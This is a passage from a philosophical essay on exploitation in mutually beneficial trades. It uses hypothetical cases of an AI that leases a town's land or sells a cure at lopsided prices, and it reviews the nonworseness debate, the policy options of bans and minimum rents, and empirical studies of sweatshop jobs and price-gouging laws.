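They classify only the third son, the one at home, as an exploiter, because he acts jointly with his father. Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, they say that people act jointly when they share an intention, adjust what they do to help each other carry it out, and all know this. The son who demands money is to blame for contributing to the exploitation, but he does not care whether his father finds the money by saving on the housekeeper or by cancelling a weekend trip. Some people involved in the lease are in positions similar to the sons'.

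| Who gains from the lease | Closest case | Exploiter? | What they may owe the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| A saver whose pension fund owns shares, and who has never heard of the lease | The son who gets a present | No | Perhaps her unfair gain, once she learns of it |
| An investor who demands higher profits and does not care how the firm makes them | The son who demands money | No, but to blame for contributing | His unfair gain |
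| A director who chooses the town and approves the way the AI bargains | The son at home | Yes | Any unfair gain, help in putting things right, and an apology |

If an AI has no intentions to share with anyone, it is a tool, and the people who used it are the direct exploiters. The director therefore cannot escape responsibility on that ground. Malmqvist and Szigeti also grant that a corporation may be an exploiter in its own right, if there can be collective agents distinct from their members. But the conditions for collective agency are demanding, and the two warn that insisting on it would excuse too many people.

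The saver's duty is the most controversial, because philosophers disagree about whether innocently benefiting from a wrong creates a duty to put it right. The saver may also owe little. If ten million people own equal shares in the firm, each gains about $100 a year from the lease, which is about $50 more than they would have gained from an equal split. The director is more to blame than the investor but doesn't necessarily owe more money, because the investor may have gained more.

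### Pressure from competitors

A firm might say that it would like to pay more rent but cannot afford to while its rivals pay less. The political philosopher Gabriel Wollner thinks that a structure is exploitative when it puts someone in a position where she has to take unfair advantage of others to earn as much as she can. Kuch argues in *The market, competition, and structural exploitation* that markets regularly do this. When a supplier in danger of going under gains an edge by taking unfair advantage of someone, its rivals come under pressure to do the same. Because any of them could go under next, a firm often has to aim for the most profit it can make just to survive.

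Arneson says that nothing in a market prevents people from offering more equal terms, and many philosophers expect competition to remove opportunities for exploitation, as it does when rival AIs bid for the town's land. Kuch replies that competition also weakens people's scruples, since the first small steps seem acceptable and make the next ones easier. An AI might not change in this way, but a firm could replace a generous AI with one that bargains harder, and a firm that refused might go out of business. Competition could therefore produce the same result.

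How good an excuse this is depends on the firm's profits. If it gains $998.9 million a year from the lease, it could pay $100 million more in rent and still gain almost $900 million. But if its rivals have equally good and cheap land, and competition for customers has reduced its gain to $5 million, it could not pay even $10 million more without making a loss. Most of the benefit of the low rent has then gone to its customers through lower prices, and they are in roughly the position of the son who received a present. The town may still have a complaint, but asking one firm to pay more would not solve the problem, because the firm would lose its customers to rivals that still paid the low rent.

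### What people might owe the AI

So far we have considered only the town's possible complaint. Whether the AI could also have one depends on whether its interests count morally. They do if things can go well or badly for it in a way that gives others a reason to care.

Suppose the AI's interests don't count and it has no owner. Then nearly all of the $999 million surplus benefits nobody, except where the AI spends it on something people need. The equal-shares rule would leave the AI $499.5 million, but no one would be worse off if the town received that too. The only reason to leave the AI anything would be to get it to accept the deal, so the best rent would be just below $1 billion. The town's complaint would also be partly about waste, because the money it didn't receive hasn't improved anyone else's life. If the AI has an owner who receives the profits, her interests do count, and the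 question becomes the familiar one of how to divide gains between people.

If the AI's own interests count, it may have a claim to a fair return. When several AIs bid for the land and the rent rises to $900 million, the winner keeps only about 10% of the surplus. The equal-shares rule can't favour only the human side, so it implies that the town then gets too much. This would not necessarily make the town an exploiter, since it may not believe it is wronging the AI and may have no power over it.

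It is also hard to say how many parties there are. If the town has 12,500 residents and the AI consists of 12,500 copies, each with its own interests, dividing the surplus equally among all of them gives the town half. If there are 125 million copies, the town should get about 0.01%, which is what it gets in the lease, so the rent that looked so unfair would give each individual an almost exactly equal share. But an AI that can easily copy itself could then increase its fair share whenever it liked. We could avoid this by counting all the copies as one party, as we would in an auction, but this seems unfair to the copies if each really has a life of its own.

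People could also exploit an AI that works for them. Suppose an AI does work worth $100 an hour, costs $2 an hour to run, and receives nothing, so its owner keeps $98. The economists A. C. Pigou and Joan Robinson developed an account in which an input is exploited if its price is less than the net amount that one more unit of it adds to production. This account covers land and machines as well as workers, so it counts both the unpaid AI and an unpaid tractor as exploited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rightly treats this as a reason not to let a definition settle whether capital can be exploited. We still have to decide whether the AI is more like a worker or a tractor.

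If the AI is more like a worker, its owner may find the $98 hard to justify. Vrousalis argues that owning things is not productive, and that labour does all the productive work, including management and coming up with ideas. If the AI does all of this work, the argument favours the AI over its owner. The owner can reply that the AI would not exist if people hadn't built it. That may entitle the builders to some reward, but parents are not entitled to everything their child earns, even though she would not exist without them.

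The owner might also say that the AI is happy to work for nothing. Vrousalis describes a woman, Charlotte, who gives away her livelihood to impress Werther. He does not love her, but he enjoys the attention and keeps accepting her gifts. Vrousalis thinks that Werther exploits her, even though she consents freely and knows what she is doing. A firm that trained its AI to want to serve would be more responsible than Werther, who did not make Charlotte love him. But Vrousalis accepts that generous giving isn't exploitative in itself. Charlotte's gifts leave her poor, whereas an AI that wants nothing except to be useful may lose nothing by working. If it has other wants, such as to avoid deletion, a fair return might mean respecting them, and money might be of no use to it.

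Ferguson's account applies to the owner as well as to the AI. If nobody can tell whether the AI's interests count, an owner who has looked into the question honestly may not be an exploiter, though the AI could still be getting less than it should. An owner who avoids the question because the answer might be expensive has much less of an excuse. A firm could exploit both the town and the AI by taking an unfair share from the town and giving nothing to the AI that negotiated the lease. The town agreed to the lease and could have refused it, but if the AI cannot refuse to work, its situation is closer to forced labour than to mutually advantageous exploitation.

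## Whether an unfair trade can be worse than no trade

A firm accused of exploiting the town through its AI can reply that nobody would have blamed it for renting no land at all, which would have left the town $100,000 a year poorer. If the firm would have deserved no blame for that, it is hard to see how it can deserve blame for the lease.

Wertheimer stated this defence and named it the nonworseness claim, though he did not accept it. Applied to the lease, the argument runs:

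1. The AI would do nothing wrong by declining to rent the town's land.
2. The lease leaves both the town and the AI better off than no lease.
3. The town agrees freely and knows what it is agreeing to.
4. The lease harms nobody else.
5. So renting the land for $1.1 million is not morally worse than declining to rent it.
6. So renting it for $1.1 million is not seriously wrong.

The first four steps are conditions, and the argument needs all of them. If the AI already owed the town $500 million, it could not defend paying $1 million by pointing out that the town prefers that amount to nothing. If the AI took the land without asking and left $1.1 million in the town's account, the town would be richer but could still object. And if the AI's work on the land flooded a neighbouring village, the town's gain would not excuse the damage.

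The claim that an unfair but mutually advantageous trade is no worse than no trade is attractive because most people who object to exploitation are concerned for the exploited. *Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation* (2016) points out that this concern seems to count against any view on which doing nothing for these people is better than trading with them. Joan Robinson remarked that being exploited by capitalists is a small misery compared with not being exploited at all.

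### Sweatshops and price gouging

People have mostly used the nonworseness claim to defend sweatshops. *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim* (Kates 2022) gives the example of two American firms, one that makes its electronics in Chinese sweatshops and another that makes them in automated factories in California. People condemn the first firm and praise the second, although only the first helps poor Chinese workers.

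Zwolinski argued in a 2007 article that most people in rich countries do nothing to help poor workers abroad, while a sweatshop owner at least offers them a better job than they had. The owner therefore behaves worse than everyone else only if dealing with his workers gives him a special responsibility to them. Wertheimer called this idea the interaction principle. Zwolinski found the obvious arguments for it unconvincing and left it to critics of sweatshops to produce a better one.

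A year later, in his article on price gouging, he argued that such a principle would be unfair. A trader who brings generators to a disaster area does more for the victims than someone who stays at home. If trading obliged him to charge less, he would have a heavier burden than the person who did nothing, and only because he had already done more than he had to.

Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, notes that Zwolinski's conclusion changed. In 2007, Zwolinski mainly argued that governments and consumers should not do things that would cost sweatshop workers their jobs. This is a claim about moral force, and someone could accept it while believing that sweatshop owners act wrongly. His later argument is about moral weight, because it implies that the owners do nothing wrong.

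### Ferguson's paradox

Ferguson has shown that the nonworseness claim causes trouble when we combine it with other plausible beliefs. He uses a slightly stronger version, on which a beneficial trade is better than no trade and not merely no worse. Suppose the fair rent for the town's land is $500.5 million, and consider three claims:

- It is wrong to trade on unfair terms.
- A consensual trade that benefits both sides and harms nobody else is morally better than no trade.
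- Anything it is permissible to do is morally better than anything it is wrong to do.

The first claim implies that renting the land for $1.1 million is wrong. The second implies that doing so is still better than declining to rent. If declining were permissible, the third claim would make it better than the unfair lease, which contradicts the second. Declining must therefore also be wrong, so the AI has a duty to rent the land. The same reasoning would make it wrong to walk past a market stall whenever you and the seller could both gain if you bought an apple. Almost everyone thinks that ordinary trades are optional, so at least one of the three claims must be rejected.

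Ferguson's solution is to weaken the second claim. He proposes that when two people could both gain from trading, at least one possible trade is better than no trade, but the others may be worse. The fair lease then ranks first, no lease second and the unfair lease last. He thinks renting unfairly is worse than declining to rent because the AI could have paid a fair rent and chose not to.

This solution would fail if the only beneficial trades available were unfair ones. Ferguson replies that this cannot happen in an ordinary trade. A fair price divides the gains, so it must lie between the least the seller would accept and the most the buyer would pay. Any trade that could benefit both sides can therefore be made at a fair price. He allows an exception for a thief who offers to sell a stolen car back to its owner. The fair price is then zero, but the thief has a duty to return the car, so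 he was never free to refuse the trade.

On this view, competition lowers the fair rent but does not make one impossible. A firm that gains only $5 million from the land at the current rent could pay at most $6.1 million, and splitting the gains equally would set the rent at about $3.6 million. However, the fair rent may not be on offer. For example, a local manager might have authority only to accept or refuse the firm's standard terms.

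A larger problem is that Ferguson ranks having no lease above having an unfair one. If the AI won't pay a fair rent, leaving is apparently the better choice, even though the town would lose $100,000 a year. Faraci objects that an unfair gain seems more valuable than poverty that is nobody's fault, and that the ranking makes it hard to explain why outsiders should let the trade go ahead. Ferguson's later view, that valid consent overrides the wrong of an unfair share, gives up the ranking but keeps the claim that outsiders should not interfere.

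### Wrong, but better than nothing

Another way out is to reject the third claim and hold that an act can be wrong even though it turns out better than something permissible. Faraci defends such a position, which he calls the Reasonable View. He imagines an owner who could easily pay a worker more but offers him less than he needs to live on. The job is still the best the worker can get. According to the Reasonable View, the owner acts wrongly, but nobody else should do anything that would make her withdraw the offer.

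Faraci thinks much of the nonworseness claim's appeal comes from an ambiguity in "morally worse". It can mean that one outcome is less good than another, or that one act is more wrong than another. A surgeon who kills one patient and uses his organs to save five others may bring about a better outcome than a surgeon who lets the five die, yet most people think only the first does wrong. Similarly, the lease could have better results than no lease and still be the more wrongful choice.

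Most people think an outsider should stop the surgeon, but many think nobody should stop the worker from taking the job. Faraci explains this difference by the options open to each person. Suppose that making others better off is good but optional, that people who create gains together must divide them fairly if they permissibly can, and that nobody may force a person to do what she has a right not to do. On these assumptions, the AI and an outsider face different choices.

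| Outcome | Town's gain per year | Can the AI bring it about? | Can an outsider bring it about? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease at $1.1 million | $0.1 million | Yes | Yes, by doing nothing |
| No lease | Nothing | Yes | Yes, by driving the AI away |
| Lease at $500.5 million, offered willingly | $499.5 million | Yes | No |
| Lease at $500.5 million, under compulsion | $499.5 million | No | Only by forcing the AI to deal |

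The AI can make the town much better off with a fair trade, so it has no excuse for an unfair one. An outsider who isn't allowed to force the AI to deal must choose between an unfair gain for the town and no gain, and has good reason to allow the unfair gain. All this assumes that outsiders have no acceptable way to raise the rent without losing the tenant. Faraci assumes this for the sake of argument and accepts that it may be false of real sweatshops.

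Ferguson objects that a moral principle is inconsistent if it forbids an act that would produce more of what it is meant to promote. Faraci replies that this assumes the point of every moral principle is to promote good outcomes. Acting fairly may matter in itself, and a duty to act fairly need not be a duty to maximize fairness in the world.

Faraci argues that even people who judge acts only by their outcomes can accept the Reasonable View. They could give fairness priority over welfare when a person can secure both, and give welfare priority when she has to choose between them. The AI could secure both, so its unfairness counts heavily against it, whereas the outsider has to choose, so the town's gain comes first. Faraci admits that he designed these priorities to produce the right answers, but they still show that the view is consistent, which is enough to answer someone who denies it.

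### Why dealing with someone might create a duty

Consistency does not explain why the AI should owe the town more after renting its land than before, and Zwolinski is right to find this kind of change puzzling. Faraci grants that it would be bizarre if people had no duty to give to charity but, once they gave anything, had to give 10% of their income. If concern for the poor is strong enough to require the rest of that 10%, it also requires the first dollar.

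But the AI and the town create the surplus together, so the town's share is not a gift from the AI. Before the lease there was no surplus, so the question of who should have it did not arise. The duty to divide it fairly therefore does not come from the same concern that made dealing with the town optional.

Kates illustrates this point with a cake. If a man bakes a cake alone, he can offer his neighbour as small a slice as he likes. If he has the oven and the ingredients but needs her skill, neither could bake the cake without the other. The cake then belongs to both of them, and he cannot decide on his own how much she gets. Kates thinks defenders of the nonworseness claim speak as if every trade were like the first case when they say that firms "help" workers or "provide" them with benefits.

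Following the philosopher John Broome, Kates holds that each person should get a share in proportion to the strength of her claim. He does not say how to measure this strength, and the town's fair share of the lease depends heavily on the measure. The town did no work and did not make the land, but if an oven counts as a contribution, land should count too. The town's claim looks as strong as the AI's if the test is whether either side could have produced anything alone. If claims instead depend on how much each side adds, the strength of the town's claim depends on the AI's alternatives. When the AI could do nearly as well on the next-best site, the town's land might add only $31 million, though that is still 28 times the rent the town gets.

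The patient has a weaker complaint of exploitation than the town on Kates's account, because she did not help to make the cure. Kates reaches the same conclusion about price gouging, where customers have usually done nothing to produce the goods they need. He thinks there may still be other grounds for criticizing the seller when people cannot get necessities. But his argument cannot show that selling her the cure is exploitative, unless perhaps the AI discovered it by studying patients like her.

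The firm might reply that the town gave up any claim to a larger share when it signed. Powell and Zwolinski argue that even if dealing with workers creates new duties towards them, the workers can waive these duties to get the job. Faraci answers that if a man owes you $100 and will pay only $50, you may take the $50 because it is all you can get, but he still owes you the rest. The town can likewise accept $1.1 million without agreeing that this is all it should have.

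Kates adds that a worker who waived her claim would make it harder for others to insist on theirs, because an employer has no reason to pay a fair wage if someone else will work for less. For towns renting sites to an AI, this argument would be weak if the AI badly needed more sites than there were towns, and strong if 50 towns were competing for one AI. But it seems harsh to expect a poor town to protect the other 49 by insisting on a fair rent and perhaps getting nothing. The example of the debt does not imply that the town has to do this.

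### Should an unfair AI walk away?

If renting the land unfairly is wrong but not renting it is permissible, an AI can avoid wrongdoing by leaving. The town would then be worse off than under either a fair or an unfair rent. A duty meant to protect weaker parties would be strange if it led scrupulous AI systems to avoid them while unscrupulous ones kept trading with them.

The philosopher Joe Horton raised this problem with an example about rescue. A building is about to collapse on two children. You can save one by holding open a small gap, or both by holding open a larger one, and either rescue will crush both your arms. It seems permissible to save neither child, because the sacrifice is so great, but wrong to save only one, because you could save the other with no further injury. But if one option is permissible and another is wrong, it seems you ought to choose the permissible one. It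 would follow that you ought to let both children die rather than save one, which is absurd.

Horton's solution makes your duty depend on what you are willing to give up. If you are willing to lose your arms to save one child, you can't use that loss as an excuse for not saving the other, so you ought to save both. If you still won't save both, you ought to save one rather than neither. Applied to the lease, this would mean that an AI willing to deal with the town ought to pay a fair rent, and that if it won't, it should still sign the unfair lease rather than leave.

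Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, doubts that willingness can make this difference. Suppose two people keep their arms and let the children die, but one had been willing to make the sacrifice until the last moment. On Horton's account, only the one who had been willing acted wrongly, so selfish people are required to do less. This would be a serious loophole for AI systems, because a firm could escape the duty by building a system that would always rather leave than pay a fair rent.

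Pummer's own answer relies on conditional permissions, which apply only if you are not going to do some other thing. He imagines that you can press one button to save a hundred children, or a different button to save the same hundred and also stop another child from losing a foot. Either button will drop you into burning coals. You may refuse to press either, but it is wrong to save the hundred and needlessly let the other child lose a foot. Yet if you are not going to press the second button, you are still permitted to press the first, because it would be absurd to say that you must let the hundred die.

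If we extend this to trade, then given that an AI is not going to pay a fair rent, it is permitted to rent the land for $1.1 million. It still does wrong, because it could have paid more, but it has no duty to leave.

The rescuer can save the second child without any further sacrifice, whereas paying a fair rent instead of the low one would cost the AI $499.4 million a year. Muñoz, in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, tries to cover both kinds of case. He thinks that whether an act is permissible depends on the moral reasons in its favour and on any prerogative the person has, meaning a right to put her own interests first. The AI may have a prerogative to stay out of the town's affairs without having one to deal with the town unfairly. So the unfair lease can be wrong even if the moral reasons for declining it are no stronger than those for signing it.

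Muñoz admits that this does not explain why people who have a right to put their own interests first may not do so by taking a large profit. He thinks some further feature of exploitation must explain it, and Kates's argument about the cake offers one. If part of the gain already belongs to the town, the AI's right to put its own interests first does not entitle it to keep that part, just as it would not entitle it to keep money it owed.

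An AI that avoids the town may also trade instead with a partner who needs the money less. Kates discusses an example from Berkey in which an employer can hire a very poor worker or a comfortable one. Hiring the comfortable worker at a fair wage exploits nobody, but Berkey thinks it might be better to hire the poor one, even at an unfair wage. Kates accepts that this may be right, because other duties can outweigh the duty not to exploit people. By the same reasoning, an AI that leaves a hungry town for a rich one to keep its dealings fair may have its priorities wrong. Paying the hungry town a fair rent would be better than either option.

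### When refusing is wrong too

So far we have assumed that the AI may refuse to trade. Horton (2019), in *The Exploitation Problem*, considers cases in which people consent to exploitation because they would otherwise suffer, and asks whether we should leave them to suffer rather than exploit them. According to Muñoz, Horton's answer is that refusing is sometimes wrong.

In Horton's example, Bob needs $1,000 for an operation to save his sight. You offer him the money if he works in your sweatshop for 100 days, 16 hours a day, without breaks. The work is worth much more than $1,000 to you, so you could give him shorter hours and better conditions and still break even. Horton holds that it is wrong not to spare someone significant harm if you can do so at no cost to yourself or others and without breaking any other moral rule. On this view, refusing to help Bob and exploiting him are both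 wrong, but refusing is worse.

Of all the replies, this one gives an AI the least reason to walk away, because leaving a person in serious need would also be wrong. But it applies only where someone faces significant harm. If the town is comfortable, the AI does it no such harm by staying away, so Horton's principle does not help explain what is wrong with a low rent. If the town is short of food, it would be wrong for the AI simply to leave, and it should raise the rent it pays until people can eat or it no longer gains from the lease.

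Muñoz objects that a deal on which the stronger side breaks even may not be available. His example is foreign domestic workers in Hong Kong, many of whom work 15 hours a day, six days a week, and must leave the country if they lose a job and cannot find another within two weeks. The government could treat them better, but it probably doesn't know which terms would leave Hong Kong exactly as well off as admitting nobody. Horton could then say the arrangement isn't wrong, but it still looks exploitative. The objection is weaker for a superior AI, which should be able to work out its break-even point quite accurately.

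Muñoz also notes that some favours may be optional even if they leave the person who does them no worse off overall, such as donating bone marrow for full compensation. This seems right when the favour involves a person's body, but it is less plausible when the AI would only have to sell something at cost.

Most help requires some sacrifice, so Horton's principle would rarely apply if even a small sacrifice excused a refusal. The LessWrong forum post *If all trade is voluntary, then what is exploitation* suggests a looser test of whether a company could do small things that would make a big difference to its workers' lives. A duty of this kind would cover more cases, but we would have to decide how small the sacrifice must be. For an AI that gains nearly $1 billion a year from one lease, even a sacrifice of $1 million would be small.

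### The right to refuse the patient

If the patient pays the $10 that the cure costs to supply, the AI loses nothing by saving her, so on Horton's principle it must not refuse. Even if she had no money, a duty to save a life for $10 would not be very demanding. The first condition of the nonworseness claim therefore probably fails, and the AI cannot excuse a price of $150,000 by comparing it with a refusal, because refusing would also have been wrong.

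This doesn't mean the AI has to charge only $10. Even at $150,000, it spares her the greatest harm, death. Under Horton's principle, that price is wrong only if losing three quarters of her savings is itself a significant harm. That is likely if she needs the money to live on, and less likely if the remaining $50,000 is plenty for her.

An AI that had to sell the cure at $10 could not recover its research costs, so it would have had no reason to look for the cure. It seems better to apply the principle to the project as a whole and count research among the costs the price must cover for the AI to break even. If enough patients would buy the treatment at that price, the AI would have a duty to do the research, provided it gave up nothing by doing so. Its computing power could usually earn money elsewhere, so it would usually have no such duty.

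A defender of the nonworseness claim could instead deny that anyone has a duty to sell the cure. This would save the argument, but it has an implausible consequence. Faraci discusses a case from Powell and Zwolinski in which someone offers a drowning man a place on his boat for $10,000. If the boat's owner had a right to sail past, the nonworseness claim would imply that he does nothing seriously wrong by charging $10,000. Faraci says that even Powell and Zwolinski seem to find this hard to believe. He thinks the price would be wrong whether or not there was a duty to rescue, though anyone with no other way to save the man should let him pay it.

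### Harm to other people

The AI's right to refuse the town is more secure, but the lease may not meet the condition that nobody else is harmed. Malmqvist has criticised the nonworseness claim by arguing that mutually beneficial trades often hurt third parties. The translators' sales of their corrections to an AI company clearly fail the condition, because each sale costs the other 999 translators a dollar each, or $999 in total.

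The effect of one lease can be much harder to see. Suppose 200 leases each add one cent a month to rents in a region. Together they raise rents by $2 a month, which is enough to cancel what a renting household gains from its town's lease. A defender who examined the leases one at a time could say that each did almost no harm.

Wenner and Gray observe in *Structural Injustice, Exploitation, and Static Non-Ideal Theory* that debates about exploitation often deliberately take the surrounding institutions as given. This makes it easier to judge a single trade, and it is reasonable when the trade has no noticeable effect on those institutions. But when a few AI systems make thousands of similar deals, those deals help determine everyone's alternatives. Judging whether the resulting economy would be acceptable therefore takes more than checking that each lease meets the condition.

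One could reply that higher rents are not harm in the relevant sense. Anyone who buys a house makes houses slightly more expensive for others, and few people think this wrongs them. If every such effect counted, hardly any trade would satisfy the fourth condition, so the nonworseness claim would rarely apply. A defender of the claim can avoid this by counting only losses that violate someone's rights. The lease would then satisfy the condition, but this would no longer show that other people were as well off as before.

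### What the claim still establishes

When all four conditions hold, the nonworseness claim gives good reason to think that the lease has a better outcome than no lease, at least for the people involved. But the AI could also have paid more, so the claim does not show that the AI acts permissibly. It would show this only if nothing mattered except people's welfare and consent, and a critic who believes that fairness also matters has no reason to accept that.

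If the AI had no right to refuse, comparing the sale with no trade is still useful for judging which of two wrongs is worse. Selling the cure for $150,000 is much less bad than letting the patient die, so anyone who can neither supply the cure nor get the price reduced should be very reluctant to stop the sale. The seller still deserves no credit for making it, just as a man who pays half of what he owes is still in debt, although his creditor is better off than if he had paid nothing.

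If the trade harms other people, the claim no longer shows even that trading is better than not trading. Stopping only one translator from selling her corrections would not help her, but stopping all the sales would leave every translator better off. In the case of the lease, only the households whose rents have gone up could object on these grounds, since the town itself would lose if the AI left.

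## Choosing whether to forbid, cap or compensate

Suppose everyone agrees that the AI acts wrongly by renting the town's land for only $1.1 million a year. If the government bans the lease, the AI loses the land, but the town also loses $100,000 a year. The wrong can therefore be serious, and so have considerable moral weight, without having the moral force to justify a ban.

Some people think that the state may stop a trade only if it harms someone or violates someone's rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if the state may not force two sides to trade, it can seem irrational to forbid a trade that both want. But critics of paid surrogacy and organ sales often want to ban such trades, or have courts refuse to enforce the contracts, even if everyone involved consented and gained. Refusing to enforce the lease would amount to a ban, because the AI would not build on the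 land if it expected the town to demand ten times the rent afterward.

A ban is easier to defend when people who trade make one another poorer, as the translators do when they sell their corrections. It might also help people who don't know that they could get better terms. The town can see that $1.1 million is more than $1 million, but it may not know that the land is worth $1 billion to the AI. Philosophers call interfering for this reason soft paternalism. But if the government knew what the land was worth to the AI, it could tell the town instead of banning the sale.

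### Changing the trade or changing the alternatives

Allen Wood distinguishes two responses to exploitation. Interference acts on the trade itself, for example by prohibiting it. Redistribution gives vulnerable people resources so that they no longer need to accept bad offers. Wood warns that preventing exploitative trades risks "consigning the vulnerable person to an even worse fate than being exploited". A ban on sweatshops, for example, takes away jobs without relieving the poverty that made them attractive. A safety net lets workers turn those jobs down while keeping them available to anyone who still wants one.

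Redistribution only works if it removes the vulnerability being exploited. Money helps a worker who takes a bad job because she can't afford to look for a better one. The town is already comfortable, but only one AI wants the land, so a government grant would make the town richer without doing much to raise the rent. An employer can likewise underpay someone who has enough to live on and works only for spending money. The patient is vulnerable because she has a fatal disease and only one seller has the cure, so she needs a second source.

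### A minimum rent

Wertheimer gave a strategic argument for interfering with mutually advantageous exploitation. If the law forbids a rescuer without rivals to charge an exorbitant price, she may offer her help at a reasonable one, because she would rather earn that than nothing. The argument does not apply in a highly competitive market, where sellers could not offer a lower price.

Suppose the law sets a minimum rent of $300 million a year. If the AI has no other site, it still signs, because it gains $700 million. The town now gains $299 million instead of $0.1 million. But if the AI can rent equally good land for $1.1 million in a town without the rule, it goes there, and the first town loses even the $0.1 million gain.

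| The AI's best alternative | Most it would pay the town | Effect of a $300 million minimum | Town's gain over no lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | It signs | $299 million |
| A worse site, where it would make $969 million | $31 million | It leaves | Nothing |
| An equally good site at $1.1 million | $1.1 million | It leaves | Nothing |
| An equally good site with the same minimum rent | $300 million | It signs with one of the two towns | $299 million or nothing |

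A minimum rent therefore works when the AI has surplus to give up and no better option elsewhere. Whether the AI stays also depends on how high the minimum is. If it could make $969 million elsewhere, a minimum of $300 million would drive it away, but a minimum of $30 million would still gain the town $29 million.

The town may not know which row of the table it is in, but its present rent is so low that it has little to lose by finding out. It risks $0.1 million a year for a chance of another $298.9 million, so the rule would be a good bet even if the AI had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of staying. A price cap on the cure is a much more dangerous bet for the patient, who dies if the AI responds by refusing to sell. The risk of interfering with a trade depends on how much the weaker side loses if the trade disappears, so the most unfair trades aren't always the riskiest to interfere with.

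An AI with many leases might also refuse a rent it could easily afford. Suppose it rents 1,000 sites at $1.1 million each, and the other 999 towns will copy the first town's rule if it works. If the AI walks away from the first site, it gives up the $700 million it could still have made there, but it saves about $299 billion a year if this deters the other towns. A single law covering all 1,000 towns would remove this reason to refuse, because refusing would then mean giving up every site.

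### Factory jobs in Ethiopia and Indonesia

Some evidence about how these policies work comes from cases where the stronger side is an ordinary firm. Blattman and Dercon (2018), in *The Impacts of Industrial and Entrepreneurial Work on Income and Health*, tested whether low-paid industrial jobs leave people better off. They worked with five Ethiopian firms, including a garment factory, a shoe factory and a flower farm. According to *Comparing the Impacts of Industrial Jobs and Self-Employment in Ethiopia*, a summary from the poverty research network J-PAL, they randomly divided 947 job applicants, most of them young women, into three groups. The first group received a job offer, the second received about $300 and five days of business training, and the third received neither. The jobs took 45 to 50 hours a week and typically paid $1 to $1.50 a day.

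A year later, the people with job offers were earning no more than those who had received nothing. Nearly a third had quit within a month and 77% within the year, many without another job to go to. Each month of industrial work raised the chance of a serious health problem by one percentage point. The grant did more good at first, raising weekly earnings by $1, or about a third. In an earlier version of the paper, *Occupational Choice in Early Industrializing Societies*, Blattman and Dercon (2016) found that the grant also halved the likelihood of taking an industrial job later. After five years, however, earnings, employment and health were almost the same in all three groups.

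This is a reason not to assume, as defenders of the nonworseness claim often do, that people must have gained from a job they chose. But it doesn't show that a ban would have helped. Most applicants took industrial work to cope with some setback, and a ban would have taken away that last resort.

The grants offer some support for Wood's idea of redistribution, since people with a better alternative avoided the factories. But an extra $1 a week adds up to only about $260 over five years, less than the grant itself, and the gain did not last that long. A regular income might do better than a single payment. We also can't tell from the trial whether factories would raise wages if every applicant had a grant, because only some did.

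The same results may not hold in an economy with superior AI. The Ethiopian applicants used their grants mostly to work for themselves, often in retail trade. If an AI could undercut every small trader, a $300 grant would buy a much weaker alternative, or perhaps none.

In *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism*, Harrison and Scorse (2010) studied interference instead, looking at activists' campaigns in the 1990s for better conditions in Indonesian factories. Their data covered manufacturers from 1990 to 1996, including those in districts that made goods for Nike, Reebok and Adidas. They compared wage growth at foreign-owned and exporting firms in the targeted regions and industries before and after the campaigns began.

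The campaigns substantially raised real wages. They also reduced profits and investment and made smaller plants more likely to close, but Harrison and Scorse found no significant effect on employment, as surviving plants hired enough people to make up for the closures. Indonesia was also raising its minimum wage in the same period, which reduced unskilled employment. In an earlier version of the paper, Harrison and Scorse estimated that the campaigns and the minimum wage increases together raised the real wages of unskilled workers at targeted plants by 50%.

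These results are roughly what Wertheimer's argument would predict. The campaigns targeted producers for famous brands, which probably had more profit to give up than the average firm, while the minimum wage applied to everyone. But finding no significant effect on jobs does not prove there was none, and the campaigns probably encouraged some plants to leave the country. A superior AI might find it much easier to leave than a shoe factory would, unless it needed something it could not get elsewhere, such as a particular piece of land.

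The closures matter because a small plant with little profit may not have been exploiting anyone. Kuyumcuoğlu argues that no theory of exploitation condemns every sweatshop, and that critics who want to interfere with all of them need some other reason. Similarly, a minimum payment that is right for an AI making $1 billion from a site could end a harmless trade with an AI that barely breaks even.

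### What people think of price rises

Campaigns like those in Indonesia depend on what the public considers unfair. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) studied this in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, using telephone surveys of randomly selected residents of Toronto and Vancouver. Of 107 people asked about a hardware shop that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm, 82% said this was unfair. But 79% of 101 people found it acceptable for a grocer to pass on a 30-cent rise in the wholesale price of lettuce to customers.

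Their answers about wages followed a similar pattern. In one scenario, a photocopying shop pays its employee $9 an hour, and unemployment rises until other shops can hire reliable workers for $7. Most respondents (83%) objected to the owner cutting the employee's wage to $7, but 73% found it acceptable to pay a replacement $7 after the employee left.

Kahneman and colleagues explain this by dual entitlement, the belief that customers and workers are entitled to the terms they are used to and the firm is entitled to its usual profit. On this view, the firm may raise prices to protect that profit, but not to profit from a snowstorm. They describe this belief without claiming that it is correct. They add that the usual terms serve as the standard because they are normal, not necessarily because they are just, and that people can get used to terms they once thought unfair.

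People who think this way might not object to the lease, however much the AI gains, because it takes away nothing the town was used to. They might also accept a cure that costs $150,000 from the day it goes on sale, even if they would be furious about a rise from $10 to $150,000. Many trades with a superior AI would be new, so they would have no earlier price to compare. The public might therefore be quicker to notice an AI that raised its prices than one that took nearly all the surplus from the start.

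### Do price-gouging laws work?

Most American states have laws against price gouging in an emergency. Many of these laws allow a seller to pass on higher costs, as the survey respondents did. Dinerstein, Lucas and colleagues (2025) provide the best recent evidence on the effects of these laws in a preliminary draft, *The Effects and Effectiveness of Emergency Price Controls During Natural Disasters*. They used weekly sales of 20 kinds of goods at more than 60,000 stores from 2006 to 2019 to compare the weeks around hurricanes, severe storms and snowstorms with ordinary weeks.

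In the week of a disaster, sales of flashlights rose by 88% and their average price by about 8%, while the prices of most other goods hardly changed. But more than one store in 30 raised the price of flashlights by at least 50%. Higher costs are unlikely to explain such large increases, because wholesale prices did not noticeably change and a truck delivery cost only about 6% more.

The laws seem to have made little difference. Large price rises were at least as common in states with a law as in states without one. In the 12 states with a numerical limit, prices exceeded it about 253,000 times, although some of these were probably ordinary fluctuations. But the economists found no case before 2020 in which a state prosecuted a shop for overcharging for such goods. Their study therefore shows the effect of passing a law without enforcing it, and doesn't test price caps.

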